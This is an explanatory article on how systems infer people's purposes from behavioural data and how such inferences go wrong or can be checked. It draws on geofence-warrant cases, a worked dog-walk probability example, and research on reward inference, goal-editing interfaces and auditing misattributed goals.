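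The police had obtained a geofence warrant, which requires a company to identify the devices that were in a certain area at a certain time. Google first gives the police data without names, and they can then ask for more about the users who interest them. McCoy's data showed him passing the house three times within an hour, which the police found suspicious, according to a brief to the US Supreme Court from the Innocence Project (2026), which works to free wrongly convicted people. The police sought all the data in his Google account.

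Google's record of the ride and McCoy's description of it in his fitness app were both correct. But the police had only his positions and the times, and they inferred from these that he might be a burglar. Someone planning a burglary might well pass a house three times, but so would anyone riding laps past it, and McCoy lived less than a mile away. All three passes followed from his decision to ride in loops, so they were much weaker evidence than three separate visits would have been.

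In January 2020, Google told McCoy that it would release his data to the police. He hired a lawyer, who fought the warrant before Google had handed over his personal information, and the police did not pursue him further. His lawyer told The Markup that nothing connected McCoy to the burglary except Google's record that he had been on the street.

The Innocence Project's brief also describes a much more damaging case, though the police were wrong about who was there, not about anyone's purpose. In 2018, police in Arizona arrested Jorge Molina for murder because a phone logged into his Google account had been near the shooting. Within a day they had evidence that he was two miles away, and they learned that his stepfather had been using his old phone. Molina spent six days in jail and lost his job and his car. The Innocence Project argues that location data can encourage police to interpret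 other evidence to fit the suspect they already have.

The law and the technology have both changed since then. In 2023, Google announced that it would store location history on users' own devices rather than centrally. In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie v. United States* that police carry out a search under the Constitution when they obtain someone's location history from a company. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant in that case was reasonable (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy*, 2026). These changes may limit who gets location data, but they don't make it easier to tell from the data why someone was in a particular place.

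### How often this happens

We can't tell from case reports how often systems or institutions act on a wrong purpose. To calculate a rate, we would need to know how many times they acted on an inferred purpose and how many of those inferences were wrong. Nobody has either number for geofence warrants. The Markup found no central record of these warrants, and the Innocence Project says the number of wrongful arrests and convictions they have caused is unknown, partly because courts often seal the warrants. Google told a court that geofence requests rose by 1,500% between 2017 and 2018, but it hadn't published exact totals when The Markup reported on them.

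Dartmouth's figures don't provide an error rate either, because the school eventually dropped every case without establishing which students had cheated. The error rates for advertising profiles can't substitute for one, because many of the false interests in those profiles never affect what a person sees.

Published cases probably make the typical harm look worse than it is, because reporters are more likely to write about an expulsion than about a bad restaurant suggestion. They also leave out people who couldn't challenge a decision. McCoy hired a lawyer, and several of the Dartmouth students whose cases were dismissed early had paid for lawyers or technical experts. One accused student told The Dartmouth that others "didn't know to fight".

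The main obstacle to correcting minor errors is that people don't find out about them. Caswell noticed Gemini's mistake because Gemini mentioned her book in a reply about chicken. If it had chosen a quicker recipe for the same reason but not said so, she would probably have cooked it without knowing Gemini had assumed anything about her.

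## How a wrong purpose can be detected

People rarely discover a wrong purpose by chance. Detecting one takes a different kind of evidence, not just more of the same behavior, because behavior that fits two purposes equally well doesn't change the odds between them.

### A week without the dog

Suppose the dog goes to stay with the woman's sister for a week. The tracker still gives a 60% probability that she walks for exercise and 40% that she walks for the dog. Say the chance that she stays at home on any given morning is 20% if she walks for exercise and 90% if she walks for the dog.

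On Monday she stays at home. Multiplying as before gives 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for exercise and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for the dog, so the probability of exercise falls to 25%. If she stays at home on Tuesday as well, it falls to about 7%. If she had gone out on Monday without the dog, it would have risen to 92%.

These changes are large enough to affect what the tracker should do. Under the earlier thresholds for its message about a faster route, it should still ask her at 25%, drop the subject at 7% and send the message without asking at 92%.

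The tracker can also calculate in advance how useful a morning without the dog would be. Its best guess is currently right 60% of the time. After such a morning, it would guess "dog" if she stayed in and "exercise" if she went out, and would be right with probability 0.36 + 0.48 = 84%. An ordinary morning would leave that probability at 60%.

Questions also differ in how well they distinguish between purposes. "Did you enjoy your walk?" would get much the same answers from people who walk only because the dog needs it and people who would walk anyway. "Would you have gone if someone else had taken the dog out?" would separate them. Molinaro and colleagues add that clarification matters most when the plausible interpretations would lead to substantially different actions. A tracker that only warns of rain at seven doesn't need to ask, because it would give the same warning either way.

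The calculation depends on the tracker having a record that the dog is away. Without one, a missed walk is equally likely for both kinds of walker, since each skips 10% of mornings, and the estimate stays at 60%. The mornings must also be independent evidence. If the sister took the dog because the woman had flu, a week of missed walks would show only that the woman was ill.

Engineers usually test an inferred reward function by training software to pursue it and watching what the software does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) shows how this test can miss an error. Suppose a user likes place A best, then B, then C, but the inferred reward ranks them A, C, B. The software goes to A and passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, the software goes to C, which the user likes least.

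A good test therefore removes the option that both rankings favor. An engineer can do this in a simulation. With a real person, the engineer usually has to wait for a holiday, a train strike or a house move to remove the option, or ask the person what she would do without it, though she may predict her own behavior incorrectly.

Even a perfect test of this kind compares only the purposes on the system's list. If the woman walks mainly to see her neighbors, a purpose not on the list, she will go out without the dog, and the tracker will then assign a 92% probability to exercise.

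### When none of the goals fits

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, designed a check for cases where the right purpose is missing from the list. In their main example, a person guides a robot arm to show it how to carry a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot's software allows for three things the person might care about: moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table, and keeping it away from a laptop. Each candidate goal θ gives these three features different weights, and the software assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational:

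P(x | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β × cost of x under θ)

Here x is a path, and β is again how reliably the person picks better options, with every path equally likely at β = 0. Most systems fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with the goal. If one goal explains the path well, that goal gets a high probability and a high β. If no goal explains it well, the estimate of β is low for all of them and the probability spreads almost evenly across them. The robot can then stop and ask for clarification, or ignore the demonstration.

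The researchers had 12 people guide the arm, and the check worked as intended with two instructions. When people were told to protect the laptop, the robot inferred the right goal with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they were told to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which none of the robot's goals covered, its confidence was low for every goal.

Then people followed the same instruction about their bodies from a different starting position. Some of their paths now also happened to stay clear of the laptop, and the robot inferred from one of these, with high confidence, that the person was protecting the laptop. Other paths passed close to the laptop, and the robot's confidence stayed low. When the researchers combined all 12, its confidence was fairly low again, with the laptop goal slightly ahead.

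The dog walk is like the paths that cleared the laptop, except that no neighbor's walk worsens the fit. Suppose that under either purpose, going out is worth 1 point more to the woman than staying in. The probability of a walk is then e^β / (e^β + 1), which is 50% at β = 0 and 95% at β = 3. If she walks on thirty mornings out of thirty, the highest β the system allows fits best, whether the purpose is exercise or the dog. In a tracker with only "exercise" on its list, that goal would therefore fit almost perfectly.

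A more detailed log might show that the inferred purpose fits the behavior less well. For example, someone who wanted exercise would be unlikely to stop at a dozen lamp posts. Bobu and colleagues use a similar test when someone pushes a robot arm to correct it. They compare the push with the gentlest one that would have changed the features the software measures by the same amount. If the software measures only height above the table and the person pushes mostly sideways, most of the effort looks wasted, which suggests that the person cared about something else.

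A trial with another 12 people compared this version with one that learned from every push. This version did better when the correction involved something the software couldn't represent, such as the angle of the cup, and the two did about equally well when the software could represent it.

Behavior can fit a goal poorly even when the right goal is among those the system considers. When people showed a robot how to keep a cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, but the robot's definition of the goal favored moving it down to table height at once. Single demonstrations therefore looked like a weak match for the right goal, and only all 12 demonstrations together identified it clearly.

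The warning can also come late. The system that was wrong about Alice, the procrastinator, began to model her as highly erratic (equivalent to a low β) only after she had written her paper.

Bobu and colleagues warn that the check gets weaker as the range of possible goals grows, because some goal on a longer list will usually fit. An assistant built on a language model that can write a new purpose for any behavior will hardly ever find that nothing fits.

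### Asking beforehand

Some systems can avoid inferring a purpose by asking for it first. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that does this for work on a computer. The user types an intention, which may be as vague as "study", and a language model asks up to two questions to narrow it down, such as which subject and which materials. Every two seconds, the model judges whether the screen matches the intention. If a mismatch lasts four seconds, the assistant suggests going back to work. The user can mark each message as correct or incorrect.

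To test detection, the researchers recorded 50 tasks, cut the recordings into pieces, and mixed the pieces from pairs of tasks. They treated one task in each pair as the user's intention and everything from the other as distraction. The assistant classified 80.5% of the screens correctly with only the typed intention and 87.1% when it also had answers to its questions. The answers mainly helped it catch more distraction, raising the share it detected from 63% to 75%. User feedback raised overall accuracy only a little further, to 87.8%, even though the researchers simulated ideal feedback that corrected every false alarm.

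This test is easier than it may sound because the distraction always came from a different task. Someone planning a winter trip is plainly not studying. It would be harder to tell whether a student is watching a lecture to learn or to put off an essay.

Twenty-two people then used the assistant for a week. They also spent two other weeks, in random order, one with a simple reminder and one with a program that only logged their activity. The reminder asked for an intention and repeated it every 25 minutes. The language model estimated that people were off task 10.4% of the time with the assistant and 16.6% with the reminder. People also rated their activity as slightly closer to what they had intended with the assistant (4.44 out of 5) than with the reminder (4.23).

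The estimate of time off task is partly circular, because the assistant used the same kind of judgment to decide when to interrupt. People may have learned to avoid whatever triggered the interruptions. The improvement in self-ratings makes a real benefit more likely, but the two measures agreed only weakly from session to session (correlation −0.20). They may reflect different things, or people may have rated nearly every session so highly that a closer match could not appear.

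Users marked 50 of 161 messages (31%) as incorrect. This isn't an error rate, because they chose which messages to mark and did so in only 90 sessions. They also found the assistant more disruptive than either alternative, and one user became frustrated at having to answer questions before every session.

Asking people for their goals can change the purpose that the system records. One participant said that typing a goal felt like definitively deciding what to do next. That helps someone who wants to concentrate, but a researcher who wants to learn what people would have done without being asked has to account for it. A stated intention such as "study" also leaves out the reason for studying, and few people would type an explanation before an everyday task such as walking the dog.

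### Flagging exceptions

Yang and Newman doubted that the owners of learning thermostats would put up with a special training period or regular reviews, because a thermostat matters too little to them. They proposed "exception flagging" instead, in which the device learns from ordinary adjustments without asking and the user marks the few it should ignore. The man whose pregnant daughter was visiting could have turned the temperature down and pressed a button meaning "just for now". A shop could offer a similar box to tick for presents, so that its system would ignore purchases like the knitting needles and the heavy metal tickets.

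Yang and Newman point out that people may not realize at the time that they are doing something exceptional. The man who kept adjusting his thermostat for fun, for example, noticed the problem only a week later. Exceptions might be easier to identify afterwards, but Yang and Newman did not know when or how a device should ask about them. Corrections made afterwards can also have puzzling effects. The same man later deleted the temporary settings his thermostat had kept, found that it had stopped learning, and never worked out why.

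Flagging would not help with the dog walk. It relies on the system interpreting normal behavior correctly, and the walks are the woman's normal behavior, so she has no unusual morning to flag. If she ticked "ignore this" every day, the tracker would have no walks to learn from and still no information about why she goes out.

### Checking a sample

A system can also show people some of the purposes it has inferred and ask whether they are right. Sapkota and colleagues note that reviewing every inference becomes impractical as the number grows, and suggest that Tempo could bring up the goals it has inferred only when they conflict or when it is uncertain.

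That would save effort, but it would miss high-confidence errors, such as the GUM's few false claims with high ratings. So at least some of the questions should be about claims chosen at random from all confidence levels.

A random sample has to be fairly large to find uncommon errors. Suppose one kind of error affects 5% of the claims in a large user model. The chance that 20 randomly chosen claims include at least one such error is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 claims. Few people would answer 59 questions about their motives, but a company could ask many users a few questions each and learn how often its inferences are wrong overall.

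An auditor should do extra checks on claims that could do serious harm, but count those checks separately. If half of the sample consists of claims that already look doubtful, its error rate is a poor estimate of the error rate among the rest.

### Correcting a goal in Tempo

People can correct an inferred goal more easily if they can see where it came from. At the end of their week with Tempo, the 14 participants used two views to edit the goals it had inferred. One showed each goal with the screenshots behind it. The other showed the hierarchy, where participants could open a goal to see its activities, then the actions under each activity, and finally the screenshots. In both views they could reword, delete or merge goals, or move evidence from one goal to another.

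| | Hierarchy | Screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Found the reasoning transparent enough | 93% | 43% |
| Found the evidence useful | 100% | 71% |

With screenshots alone, people could often tell that a goal was wrong but not what had led to it, and they used about 37% of their clicks to browse the images. The hierarchy helped them find the step where the interpretation went wrong. For example, the first author used it to find and delete the activity that had mislabeled his administrative messages. Tempo then moved those actions to a research activity and merged two of his goals.

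People in this comparison may have been reacting partly to the goals, because the hierarchy came with goals from the full version of Tempo and the screenshots with goals from the simplest version. Two participants preferred the screenshots because they were simpler or seemed to cover more. More importantly, Sapkota and colleagues measured how people felt about the editing and did not test whether the edited goals were more accurate. A language model wrote the steps in the hierarchy, and a clear chain of reasoning could make a wrong goal more convincing.

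Even with the hierarchy, participants who rejected a goal often could not supply the right one. One participant suggested that Tempo offer several alternatives. Choosing from a list would be easier than writing a goal from scratch, but people might pick the most appealing option, as some had accepted flattering goals without looking at the evidence. The list should include "none of these" and "I don't know".

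Tempo preserves a user's edits and treats them as constraints on later inferences. This prevents corrected errors from recurring, but it also preserves edits that were mistaken or are now outdated. Sapkota and colleagues suggest that future systems periodically ask people to revisit old goals.

### Measuring the distance to a known goal

In a simulation, researchers often know the true reward and can measure how far an inferred reward is from it. Comparing the rewards' numbers directly doesn't work, because doubling every number in a reward leaves the preferences unchanged, and two rewards with tiny numbers can be almost equal while ranking everything in opposite orders.

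Gleave and colleagues get round this with a distance called EPIC. It first removes bonuses that cancel out along the way, like those in the earlier example of a detour. It then finds the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a range of possible steps, and converts it:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 if the rewards express the same preferences, about 0.71 if they are unrelated, and 1 if they are opposites.

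In the dog walk example, suppose the woman cares only about whether the dog gets out, the tracker infers that she cares only about walking, and the effort of walking doesn't count. The rewards then depend only on how the morning turns out, so only the correlation matters.

| How the morning turns out | Her real reward | The inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| She walks the dog | 1 | 1 |
| Neither of them goes out | 0 | 0 |
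| The dog goes out in a garden and she stays in | 1 | 0 |
| She walks alone and the dog stays in | 0 | 1 |

If all four outcomes count equally, the correlation is zero and the distance is 0.71, so the goal the tracker inferred is unrelated to what she wants. But her log contains only mornings of the first two kinds. On those mornings alone, the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0. Gleave and colleagues say that EPIC works best when it covers all realistic steps, including ones that did not occur in training.

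*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) criticizes EPIC for ignoring how the environment works. For example, EPIC would count the two rewards from the slippery floor as different, although they lead to identical behavior there. STARC distances take the environment into account and are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. A small STARC distance also guarantees that pursuing the wrong reward can't do much damage, and a large one means that it could. In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance correlated at 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for EPIC.

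Distances like these are useful for comparing inference methods before anyone builds a product on them. They can't be used to audit a tracker, because nobody has a table of its owner's true rewards. Even in a simulation, calculating EPIC exactly requires the reward for every possible step. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes this as feasible only in small environments.

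When the true reward is unknown, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping the rewards that different methods infer and trusting the larger groups more. This is reasonable if the methods make different mistakes, but methods that share an assumption could agree on a wrong answer, as the two people who described phone recordings sometimes did.

### How far to trust people's answers

For real people, the closest substitute for a known true reward is usually their own account of their goals. Molinaro and colleagues call self-reported goals "an imperfect reference", since goals can be incomplete, change over time or become clear only on reflection. They cite a study by Bond and colleagues in which people often left out objectives that they later recognized as important. A person who doesn't mention fitness may still care about it. Molinaro and colleagues also observe that logs concern the past while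 goals concern the future, so a correct explanation of the woman's walks last month may not show what she wants from next month's.

Errors in people's answers can raise or lower a system's score. Suppose there are two possible purposes, a system is right about 80 claims out of 100, and people are right about 90. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on about 74 claims, and the system will look less accurate than it is. If people are wrong only on claims where the system is also wrong, perhaps because the purpose it inferred flatters them, they will agree on 90. The same system could therefore score anywhere from 70%, if the mistakes never overlap, to 90%.

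Molinaro and colleagues recommend presenting inferred goals as candidates for people to revise, and using the revisions to judge the inferences. This suits people who can't easily put their goals into words. But the revisions are an imperfect test, because a suggestion can influence the answer. For example, employees changed their ratings of themselves after seeing a language model's ratings of them. An auditor can reduce this problem by asking an open question before showing the system's answer.

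A system can also treat a person's answer as evidence without assuming it is true. Suppose 90% of people who walk for the dog would say so, and 20% of those who walk for exercise would also say "for the dog" because it sounds less vain. If the woman gives that answer, the probability of exercise falls from 60% to 25%, as it did after one missed morning. If she then stays at home while the dog is away, it falls to about 7%. An answer and a missed walk together are better evidence than two answers, because vanity doesn't affect whether people go for a walk and a cold doesn't affect what they say about their motives.

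### Auditing a system

An auditor could combine these checks as follows:

1. Choose some stored claims at random, and separately choose those behind the system's most consequential actions. For each one, note the logged behavior, the activity label, the inferred purpose, its confidence and anything the system did as a result.
2. Remind the person of the occasion without showing the inference. Ask what they were doing and why, and accept several reasons or "I don't know".
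3. Show them the inferred purpose among some alternatives, including one that the system inferred for somebody else. People who often accept the stranger's purpose are probably too easy to please.
4. Score the activity, the purpose and the resulting action separately. Mark a purpose as right, incomplete, wrong or unknown.
5. For purposes that matter, write down a situation in which the rival explanations predict different behavior, and check what the person does when it arises.
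6. After a correction, check whether the same claim survives in another application or returns the next time the system reads the log.

Separate scores are necessary because the three can come apart in almost any combination.

| Case | Activity | Purpose | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog walk stored as fitness, then a prompt to walk faster | Right | Wrong | Unhelpful |
| A dog walk stored as fitness, then a warning of rain at seven | Right | Wrong | Helpful |
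| A slow bicycle ride logged as a bus ride to work, then a warning about bus delays | Wrong | Right | Unhelpful |
| Visits to coffee shops stored as a love of coffee, then a whole trip planned around them | Right | Right | Unhelpful |

The rate of goal misattribution is the share of claims with the right activity that give the wrong purpose. Unknown purposes should be counted separately. Suppose that 95 of 100 sampled claims have the right activity, and that of those 95, the purpose is right or merely incomplete in 60, wrong in 20 and unknown in 15. The misattribution rate is then at least 21%, and could be up to 37% if every unknown purpose is wrong.
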